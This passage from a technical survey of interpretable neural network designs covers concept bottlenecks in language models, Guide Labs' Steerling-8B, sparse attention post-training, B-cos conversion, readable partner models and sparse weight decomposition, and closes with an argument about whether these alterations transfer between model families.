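This depends on a correction that sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept for a category other than the text's own. Without the correction, accuracy was up to 5 points lower than the ordinary model's. But the correction puts information about the text's correct category into the concept labels. If a favourable review complains about the price, its label for "overpriced" becomes zero, so the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". This is a form of leakage from the labels rather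 than from the network.

Switching off the "overpriced" unit changed the classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews called something overpriced. In the others, the unit may have been responding to something else.

The version that writes text starts from Llama 3 8B. It puts concept units next to a set of unlabelled units, and a linear layer computes the token scores from both. The model could easily rely on the unlabelled units alone. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uninformative.

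They tested this adversarial training by turning up one concept unit and checking whether the model then wrote text of that kind:

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Success without adversarial training | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 21% | 76% |

Adversarial training clearly gave the concept units more control, but the text was sometimes less natural. On Yelp reviews, its perplexity, measured with Llama 3, was 13.0, versus 6.6 for text from an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider this difference unimportant because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

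The more serious limit is the small number of concepts, which were only the datasets' own categories. A "sports" unit can set the topic of a news story, but the unlabelled units must determine most of its wording. The adversarial classifier is also linear, so the unlabelled units can keep any information about the concepts that a linear formula can't extract.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, extends this approach to tens of thousands of concepts and uses them from the start of training. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the company obtained the labels.

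The team cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model describe each chunk with several tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label the whole training set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

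Many of these labels fit only loosely. A language model rated how well they fit new chunks on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present, and the average rating was 2.9.

The team also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in the concept's chunks divided by its frequency in all text. If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. Nine people saw only these lists. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

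Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names of similar but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them. So the automatic names seem at least as good as human ones, but the 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the collection. The study also didn't test whether the units in Steerling-8B respond to what the names describe.

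### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. For each token, its transformer produces a final vector h, which a concept module splits into three parts:

h = known + unknown + remainder

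The known part is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings emerge during training. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token. The remainder is h minus the known and unknown parts.

Besides the usual loss for filling in tokens, training uses three others:

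- The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. Each label covers a whole chunk, so the concept only has to appear somewhere in it. If its activations on three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the module's probability that it appears is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, which shrinks the remainder.
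- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. As with concept whitening, removing correlation doesn't make them fully independent.

Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model can't depend on it too much. To limit leakage, the team at first replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels. They gradually stopped doing this, so by the end the model used only its own predictions and could again gain from leakage.

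The three parts always add up to exactly h because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out. Unless someone edits a concept, deleting the module from the finished model would not change its output. Even random concept vectors would give an exact split, though with a large remainder. Adding a sparse autoencoder's error as an extra term would give an equally exact split.

Steerling-8B differs from a model with such a tool attached because its training shaped h to suit the concepts. This changes the model's internals, but the concept module isn't a strict bottleneck, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

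### Steering with the concepts

Users can increase a concept's presence in the output by adding its vector to the transformer's activations in several layers, which is called steering. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that steering worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering, probably because the model had not been trained with it. The team therefore included four short phases of steering training in a second training stage, called mid-training.

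A language model judged the results for 72 concepts, giving up to 2 points for the presence of the concept and 2 for the quality of the text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

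Even after the extra training, steering was only about as good overall as putting the concept's name and description in the earlier model's prompt. Steering produced more of the concept but worse text.

Suppressing a concept also takes more than deleting its term from the sum. A concept lowers the scores of some words, so deleting it raises those scores. When the team subtracted the publishing concept, unrelated words like "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions and push the transformer's activations away from the concept.

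Although the final sum is exact, it isn't enough to predict the full effect of steering, because a change made in an earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the sum.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure what the module costs, the team trained four kinds of model: autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. They used four compute budgets for each kind, over a range of three orders of magnitude, and tried four to six model sizes per budget. They then fitted the best loss at each budget to a formula in which loss is proportional to C^−a, where C is the amount of compute. A larger a means that the loss falls faster:

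| Backbone | a without concepts | a with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

With 1,000 times as much compute, the loss falls to 66% of its original value if a is 0.060, and to 62% if a is 0.070. So the penalty for using concepts did not grow with scale on either backbone. The team describes this penalty as a small, fixed offset for each backbone, but the offset is in the exponent, so the gap in loss isn't constant.

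The concept models probably won't keep catching up at this rate. Every model had the same collection of concepts, so the module took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that shrank as the models grew, which the team thinks made the slopes too steep.

Steerling-8B has no matching ordinary model to compare it with, so the effect of its design on performance has to be extrapolated from smaller models. A formula fitted to those models predicted a loss of 2.61, fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72. Extrapolating further is uncertain. The formula's estimate of the lowest loss that concept diffusion models could ever reach has a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 2.5.

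The module was easy to move between the two backbones because it requires only a final vector and a linear last step. Only the design carried over, since each model learned its own concept vectors. Both backbones are also transformers, so the move did not test the module on a different architecture.

### Does readability improve with scale?

The team tracked the concept loss, the independence loss and two other measures. Concept contribution is the share of the score that comes from known and unknown concepts together. For concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept promotes match its name. All four improved with compute on both backbones. The results for Steerling-8B itself are more mixed:

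| Measure | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The independence loss rose sharply late in pretraining, fell after the team changed the training method, and then rose to its highest value in the version that follows instructions. The team reports that the mid-trained model's result, 1.55, beat the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on compute alone. But it was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which treated model size and the amount of text separately and fitted the small models better.

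The low concept loss means little, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has eight concepts, a model that ignores the text and gives every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 has a loss of about 0.0022. Steerling-8B's AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, reported in Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), is better evidence. It means roughly that the model gives a higher activation to a passage with the concept than to one without it 96% of the time.

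Guide Labs chose all four measures. Training directly minimises the first two, and the reconstruction loss encourages the third, so their improvement shows mainly that larger models are better at what they were trained to do. Only the fourth, concept alignment, had no loss of its own in pretraining, so its improvement in the scaling experiment is more informative. Mid-training then added a loss that is lower when a concept promotes its high-lift words.

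### The comparison with other models

The technical report also compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained with between 2 and 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models, and on six partly different benchmarks for the versions that follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
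| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the other models' average, which supports the company's description of it as competitive for its compute. The instruction-tuned version scored about 26% below. All the other models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison does not show how the design would perform against current models.

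The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. Guide Labs trained on a carefully filtered dataset, which it chose because it gave the best benchmark results among public datasets of about a trillion tokens. Better data may have partly made up for using less compute. The small models with and without concepts are a fairer test because they used the same data.

### How much of the output has a name?

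For each prediction, the team calculates concept contribution as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score. The 88% for the mid-trained model therefore includes the unknown concepts. If the known concepts contribute 1 point, the unknown ones 8 and the remainder 1, concept contribution is 90%, although only 10% comes from concepts with names. Contributions can also cancel out. If they are 5, −5 and 1, the measure is 91%, even though the remainder equals the entire score.

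Some of the unknown concepts make sense to people. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. But the company had to work out these meanings after training, as researchers do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The remainder seems to matter more during training than afterwards. According to the release announcement, removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team trained a smaller model without a remainder, performance fell enough that they kept it. Removing both the remainder and the unknown concepts would test more directly how well the model performs with only the named concepts.

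The sum also leaves nearly all of the network unexplained. It can show that "France" added 1 point to "baguette", but not why the transformer gave "France" an activation of 0.5. The concept module has about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the rest is mostly an ordinary transformer. According to the technical report, the design doesn't make the whole model understandable.

Guide Labs also advertises that the model can trace its output to the prompt and the training data, but these explanations are not exact sums. The model uses gradients to estimate how much each prompt token matters compared with a masked one, and it finds training passages similar to the output. The release announcement says these passages "drove the output", but the technical report states that the method measures similarity, not causation.

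### Evaluations from outside the company

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform based on the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B, the version with the highest independence loss. Independent tests would therefore be especially valuable, but there are few.

Barbiero and colleagues tested groups of related concepts. Suppressing a group reduced the probability of its words almost to zero, and adding the group's vectors raised that probability about as much as in an ordinary concept bottleneck. This is good evidence that the concepts can control the output. But the researchers added the vectors in early layers, so the experiment doesn't test the final sum. It also may not be fully independent, since Guide Labs thanks Barbiero for feedback on its technical report.

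*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested ways of correcting errors in Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, including replacing Steerling-8B's predicted concept activations with chosen values. It concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the information inside the models was nearly perfect. However, it describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, so it may not have used the model as intended.

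*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. The paper analyses the architecture but does not test the model's behaviour. It notes that the remainder connects the input directly to the output.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where changing an active concept changes the scores by a known amount, but it is a reasonable concern about the earlier layers. The transformer could settle on "baguette" for some other reason and then activate "France" because the label usually goes with that word, and the split would look the same as if "France" had led to "baguette".

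## Converting a network that has already been trained

Most of the alterations described so far require training a network from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model, as Arya, Rao and colleagues point out in *B-cosification* (2024). Several groups have therefore tried to make networks already in use more readable, starting from their trained weights.

Conversion can change how a network computes its answers. If it does, the explanation describes the converted network and may be wrong about the original. That doesn't matter to a developer who then uses the converted network, but it matters a lot to someone investigating why the original made a mistake. The main approaches compare as follows:

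| Approach | What stays | What training changes | Cost | What the result explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for sparse attention | Nearly the whole design, and the starting weights | All the weights, or small additions to them | One or two weeks on one GPU | The converted network |
| Swap in B-cos units | Most of the design, and the starting weights | All the weights | Often a fraction of training from scratch | The converted network |
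| Add a concept layer | Everything except the final layer | The concept layer and a new final layer | Low | A new decision based on the original's features |
| Train a readable partner | The whole original | A separate sparse model and the links to it | Very high | The partner, and the original where the links hold |
| Factorise the weights | An approximation of the weights | Nothing, or the values of the factors | Low | Approximately the original |

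### Cutting the connections between tokens

In an ordinary attention head, every token receives something from every earlier token, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each of these connections. The gate between tokens i and j is open (Aᵢⱼ = 1) with probability

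sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

and otherwise closed (Aᵢⱼ = 0), where qᵢ is the query of token i and kⱼ is the key of token j. This is a Bernoulli gate, a coin toss whose odds depend on the two tokens. If the dot product is 5, the gate opens 99.3% of the time, and if it is −5, the gate opens 0.7% of the time. The head's output is then

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × softmaxᵢⱼ × vⱼ

where vⱼ is what the head copies from token j. Suppose the softmax gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first gate is open. The head outputs 0.7 × v₁ and receives nothing at all from the other two. If every gate is closed, it outputs zero.

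The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so the pretrained weights fit without modification. At first the gates also cut some connections the model needs, but Draye and colleagues found that performance recovered within a small number of training steps.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the usual language-model loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice it works with the sum

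expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

and keeps adjusting λ. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and the model concentrates on predicting text. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and more gates close. The developer therefore chooses how much performance to give up, and the training procedure finds out how many connections that allows it to remove.

Draye and colleagues converted GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B. They set the target loss slightly above the original for each model, at 3.50, up from 3.48, for GPT-2 and 2.29, up from 2.25, for OLMo, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4% respectively. The converted GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, or fewer than ten per head in a passage of 64 tokens. The converted OLMo used 0.44% and largely kept its benchmark performance.

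The conversion took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single Nvidia H100. For OLMo, the researchers trained only small matrices added to the original weights, a common way to save memory. The passages were short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), but a preliminary test used a Llama model with a window of 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its connections, the Llama model found hidden pieces of information in long texts about as reliably as a dense version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, and 92.2% against 92.5% on another).

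### Smaller circuits, but different ones

To find circuits, the researchers ranked heads and connections by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then kept just enough of the top-ranked ones to preserve 90% of that preference. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original model and nine in the converted one. Across the other tasks, the converted models' circuits had between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer connections.

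Counting connections favours the sparser network, as it does with weight-sparse models. The reduction in heads is smaller but harder to dismiss, because both versions have the same total number of heads.

Sparse attention also helps researchers who use transcoders. These tools find features and trace how one affects another, but an effect may travel through dozens of attention heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" promote the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of this effect in the converted GPT-2, while the original needed more than forty. Tracing all such effects for one prompt took several minutes instead of several hours.

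However, conversion changes which parts of the network matter most, so the simpler circuits are not just the original ones with the unimportant parts removed. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after conversion on two tasks, and only 40–50% were the same. They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on how many heads they compared. For example, two random sets of 30 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 21%. For individual connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random.

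The researchers regard this reorganisation as the point of the method. They think the original circuits were too spread out to understand, so they did not try to preserve them. The nine heads therefore explain how the converted GPT-2 copies letters, but are only a hypothesis about how the original GPT-2 does it. The method also leaves the MLP neurons as hard to interpret as before.

### Turning an image network into a B-cos network

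Arya and colleagues convert image networks to use B-cos units, which give a large output only when the input and the weights are aligned. They noticed that an ordinary network is already close to a B-cos network. When the exponent B is 1, a B-cos unit is an ordinary linear unit except for a scaling of its weights, which makes little difference. The conversion can therefore keep the original weights and ReLUs.

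One difference is that B-cos networks receive six colour values for each pixel, adding one minus red, one minus green and one minus blue to the usual three. This allows the explanations to be shown in colour. After the usual normalisation, the three extra values are the negatives of the first three. The conversion halves each original weight in the first layer and gives the corresponding extra value the negative of that half. For example, if a weight is 4 and the normalised red value is 0.5, the old result was 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the new one is 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2.

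So far the network computes exactly what it did before, and its explanations are poor. The researchers then change it by deleting all the offsets, so that the pixels account for the whole score, and raising B from 1 to 2. Finally, they fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy. Making these changes gradually had little advantage over making them all at once.

The test of the explanations used grids of pictures from different classes and measured what share of the evidence for a class fell on the picture of that class. For ResNet-18, conversion raised this share from 21.4% to 87.6%, about the same as for a B-cos network trained from scratch (87.4%). Converting the network but keeping its offsets gave only 47.2%.

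They converted 12 networks. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1× |
| ResNet-50 (newer weights) | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |
| ViT-Ti (small transformer) | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0× |
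| ViT-L (large transformer) | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4× |
| ViT_c-L (large, with convolutions) | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | None |

The speed-up measures how much sooner the converted network matched the accuracy of the one trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues report an average of 5.2, which excludes two large transformers that never matched that accuracy. The benefit was generally smaller for larger transformers, which cost the most to train from scratch.

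Five of the converted networks were more accurate than the originals, although they had also trained for up to 90 more passes through the data. The most accurate original, ResNet-50 with its newer weights, lost 3.6 points of accuracy when converted. The result was still more accurate than the network converted from the older weights, which reached 76.5%.

The researchers also converted the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by training a new version to give the same outputs as the original. The converted CLIP came fairly close to the original's accuracy on new tasks and was better at showing which part of a picture matched a phrase. But matching the original's outputs doesn't ensure that the new version computes them in the same way.

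### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to BERT and two related language models in *B-cos LM*. These models usually need fine-tuning for each task anyway, so the researchers made the B-cos changes first, then used a single round of fine-tuning to adapt each model to both the changes and the task. This took 3,670 training steps on one task, compared with 7,330 for ordinary fine-tuning. They used a B of 1.5, because higher values made BERT less accurate and concentrated the explanations on too few words.

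Converting BERT lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point on sorting news stories and on detecting hate speech. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, which raised the error rate by about 70%. More training on ordinary text after the conversion raised film-review accuracy to 91.8%, but took ten times as many steps in total.

One test of faithfulness masks the words that an explanation rates as most important and measures how far the model's confidence drops. The B-cos explanations beat the best post hoc explanations of ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points on this test. They also beat post hoc explanations of the B-cos model itself, which is a fairer comparison because masking may affect the two models differently. Another test joins texts from different classes and checks whether the evidence for each class comes from the right text. On film reviews, one post hoc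 method did slightly better than B-cos on this second test (71.3% against 70.3%), although Wang and colleagues describe the B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful. Five people who rated 50 examples from each of two datasets found the B-cos explanations easier to understand.

The conversion can also make a model's mistakes worse. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of these examples positive, the B-cos version labeled 57%, and a version with a B of 2.5 labeled 74%. The explanation shows that the model relied on this word, so a developer has a good chance of noticing the problem, but would still have to fix it.

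All these language models classify text. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, which include most language models now in wide use.

### Adding a concept layer to a frozen network

A developer who lacks the resources to fine-tune a network can replace only its last step and leave the rest unchanged. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes the vector that a trained network computes just before its answer and measures how strongly it points in the direction of each named concept.

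To find the direction for "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of pictures with and without stripes and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector c at right angles to the boundary stands for the concept. The score for a new picture with the vector h is

(h · c) / ‖c‖²

For example, if h is (3, 1) and c is (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A new linear layer predicts the answer from these scores, and is trained with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero. The concept pictures can come from a different dataset. For a network like CLIP, the developer doesn't need any pictures, because CLIP can turn the word "stripes" into a vector.

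When the concepts don't carry enough information, the researchers add a residual, a second linear layer that reads the whole of h. They train it last, with the concept part fixed, so that it only corrects the concept part's errors. The results on some of their datasets were:

| Task | Measure | Original | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
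| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that any network can become a concept bottleneck without losing performance. This is roughly true with the residual, but the residual lets information bypass the concepts, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that this makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck. Without the residual, the loss in performance ranges from small to severe. On CIFAR-100, using concepts from CLIP's text instead of labelled pictures raised accuracy from concepts alone from 0.520 to 0.600. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the bluish-white veil that dermatologists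 look for in a melanoma.

The approach works only if the frozen network already represents the concepts. As with the bird attributes, Koh and colleagues recovered the x-ray concepts less accurately from an ordinary network than from the bottleneck models. The average correlation with the true values was 0.72 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the bottleneck models.

### Concepts that nobody chose

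*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) removes people from the process almost entirely. The language model GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and CLIP scores how well each concept matches each picture. A new layer on top of the frozen network is then trained to reproduce these scores. The method reached about 72% accuracy on ImageNet. When GPT-3 wrote a new list, the model used different concepts, but its accuracy was practically the same.

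Some of the automatic concepts are wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from models that identify birds in photographs, including "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in one such bird model with a random phrase like "bird pizza". The model could still identify birds correctly from one or two of these concepts, because each concept belonged to particular species and the automatic labeller checked for it only in pictures of those species. The label "bird pizza" therefore revealed the species, much as the corrected labels did in CB-LLM.

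Meaningless concepts can work even without such a giveaway. Suppose the frozen network's vector has two numbers, a and b, and the concept layer computes two random mixtures of them:

u = a + 2b
v = 3a − b

The final layer can recover the originals, since a = (u + 2v)/7 and b = (3u − v)/7, and then compute whatever the network's old final layer did. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) generalises this argument. If the vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts can be enough to recover them fully, even if each vector has far more than m entries. This helps to explain why random concepts did so well in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment.

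Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore examine the concept layer itself and identify two ways it can go wrong. One is that the pictures used to learn a concept look different from the pictures in the task. A direction for "stripes" learned from shirts may not work on zebras. They borrow an upper bound from research on adapting models to new data:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept pictures + ½ × divergence + smaller terms

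The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of pictures apart. If it is small, the concept should carry over. A large divergence is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the concept will fail to carry over, because this is only an upper limit.

The other problem is that the vision-language model makes labelling errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many pictures, but consistent ones do not. If the model labels every picture of sky as containing clouds, the "clouds" unit will learn to detect sky.

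Such errors can undermine one of the main benefits of a bottleneck, the ability to correct its concepts by hand. In the experiments in *Measuring What Matters*, these corrections usually made models more accurate, but could make them less accurate when the concept set was generated automatically. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead starts by extracting directions from the network's own representations, then has a multimodal model name them. This should avoid looking for concepts that the network doesn't represent, but the names can still be wrong.

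Even with perfect concepts, this approach explains only part of the original network, because a new layer makes the decision using its features. A high "stripes" score also doesn't show how the frozen layers detected stripes.

### Training a readable partner

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI left the original dense network unchanged and trained a weight-sparse model to work alongside it. Bridges connect the two models before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map, while the encoder applies a linear map and then keeps only the largest values.

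Besides the usual language-model loss, training uses three others:

- The translation loss compares f(dense activations) with the sparse model's activations at the same point, and g(sparse activations) with the dense model's.
- The dense-to-sparse loss starts a text in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model. It penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own.
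- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same in the other direction.

Ideally, every mixture of layers from the two models would give the right prediction. But with four attention layers and four MLP layers in each model, there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the researchers train only on those that switch from one model to the other only once.

The translation loss alone would not be enough, because two sets of activations can match closely on average but differ in a small detail that later layers depend on. Running the rest of the model on the translated activations reveals such errors.

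To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in a small sparse model that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, and calculated how the channel would have to change to indicate a single one. The bridge translated this into a change to the dense model's activations. When the researchers applied that change, the model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

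The other test used a channel that recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. On code ending in "return True", which needs no colon, the researchers set the channel to its value for "while True", which needs one. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and the models had only four layers. The experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model normally uses that direction in the same circuit. The two models' activations can correspond at every bridge even if the layers in between compute them differently.

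This approach also takes the most compute, because the partner is a weight-sparse model. To reduce this, the researchers suggest training a partner only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. The partner would then explain much less of the original, but might still help show that a model is safe.

### Splitting the weights instead

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in the original weights without training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

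W ≈ AB

This places a row of new units in the middle of what was a single step. A specifies the few inputs each unit reads from, and B specifies the few outputs it writes to. Suppose four inputs each connect to the same four outputs, all with equal weights. That takes 16 connections, but a single unit in the middle can produce the same result with eight, four from the inputs and four to the outputs. Deleting half of the original 16 would have changed the result. This method may therefore help where ordinary pruning fails, as pruning did in Zhang's vision transformers.

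With a limited number of connections, the approximation can't be good for every possible input. The method therefore runs some text through the original model and minimises the error on the activations h that actually occur:

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

For one matrix in GPT-2, this gave a close approximation after a few thousand tokens, while a transcoder needed about a million. The researchers then searched for circuits behind four behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun, and found that at equal accuracy their circuits needed fewer connections than the transcoder's. Single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, gave similar results.

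Counting connections again favours the sparser method. But the researchers also split the GPT-2 matrix into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly, and the resulting circuits needed more connections. So the benefit comes from the sparse connections, not just from adding units in the middle.

Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 was harder, because small errors accumulated from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90 at first. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the values of the remaining connections without adding any, which reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens in total, less than 1% of the 2.88 billion used for the model trained from scratch, although it benefited from GPT-2's original training.

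Both models had about 68% of their weights set to zero, compared with about 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so this result does not show that a converted GPT-2 could have circuits as clean as the one that closes strings. The new units are also not always easy to interpret. The researchers inspected six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. Four seemed to concern numbers or quantities, and the other two responded to syntax or names.

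One version of the method uses no text and makes AB as close to W as possible. With 75% of the connections removed, it reproduced the weights more accurately than the standard version (an error of 37% against 42%), but the model's predictions worsened more. For someone studying the original network, matching its behaviour on real text is probably more useful than matching its weights. Fine-tuning the factors improves the predictions further, but it can also change how the network arrives at them, as training did with sparse attention.

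## The argument that these changes do not transfer between model families

B-cos units moved from image networks to language models, but the part-filter loss has no obvious use in a language model. The general case against transfer has four premises:

1. Each alteration acts on a particular component of a network.
2. Other model families lack that component or use it differently.
3. The readability that the alteration produces depends on that component.
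4. Rebuilding the alteration elsewhere requires retraining and new validation.

The conclusion that the alteration does not carry over is stronger than the four premises support, even if all four are true, because the fourth implies only that rebuilding takes more work. The premises also concern different kinds of transfer. The first two are about the method, the third is about the findings, and the fourth is about the trained weights and the work of checking new ones.

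### The component each alteration needs

The first premise applies strongly to some alterations and only weakly to others. A part filter requires a map of positions, and sparse attention requires an explicit connection between each pair of tokens. But every network has weights that a developer can set to zero, and almost every network has a layer that could be turned into a concept bottleneck. A penalty in the loss may not require any particular component.

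| Alteration | Component it relies on | Where researchers have shown it | What changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | Final grid of feature maps, averaged before a linear layer | Convolutional networks | Attention can move evidence to another position |
| Part filters | The map of a single filter | Convolutional networks | The loss doesn't constrain a transformer's residual stream |
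| Prototypes | Grid of local vectors | Convolutional networks, vision transformers | Prototypes need a new design |
| B-cos units | Multiply-and-add units | Convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models that classify text | Designers must remove constants and choose B again |
| Limits on active neurons | MLP neurons | Transformers, including mixture-of-experts models | Some recurrent models have no separate MLP |
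| Sparse weights | Weight matrices | Small transformers | A recurrent memory still combines many earlier tokens |
| Sparse attention | Connections between pairs of tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models have no such list of connections to cut |
| Codebooks | Activations at a chosen point | Small transformers | A recurrent memory could carry information past the codebook |
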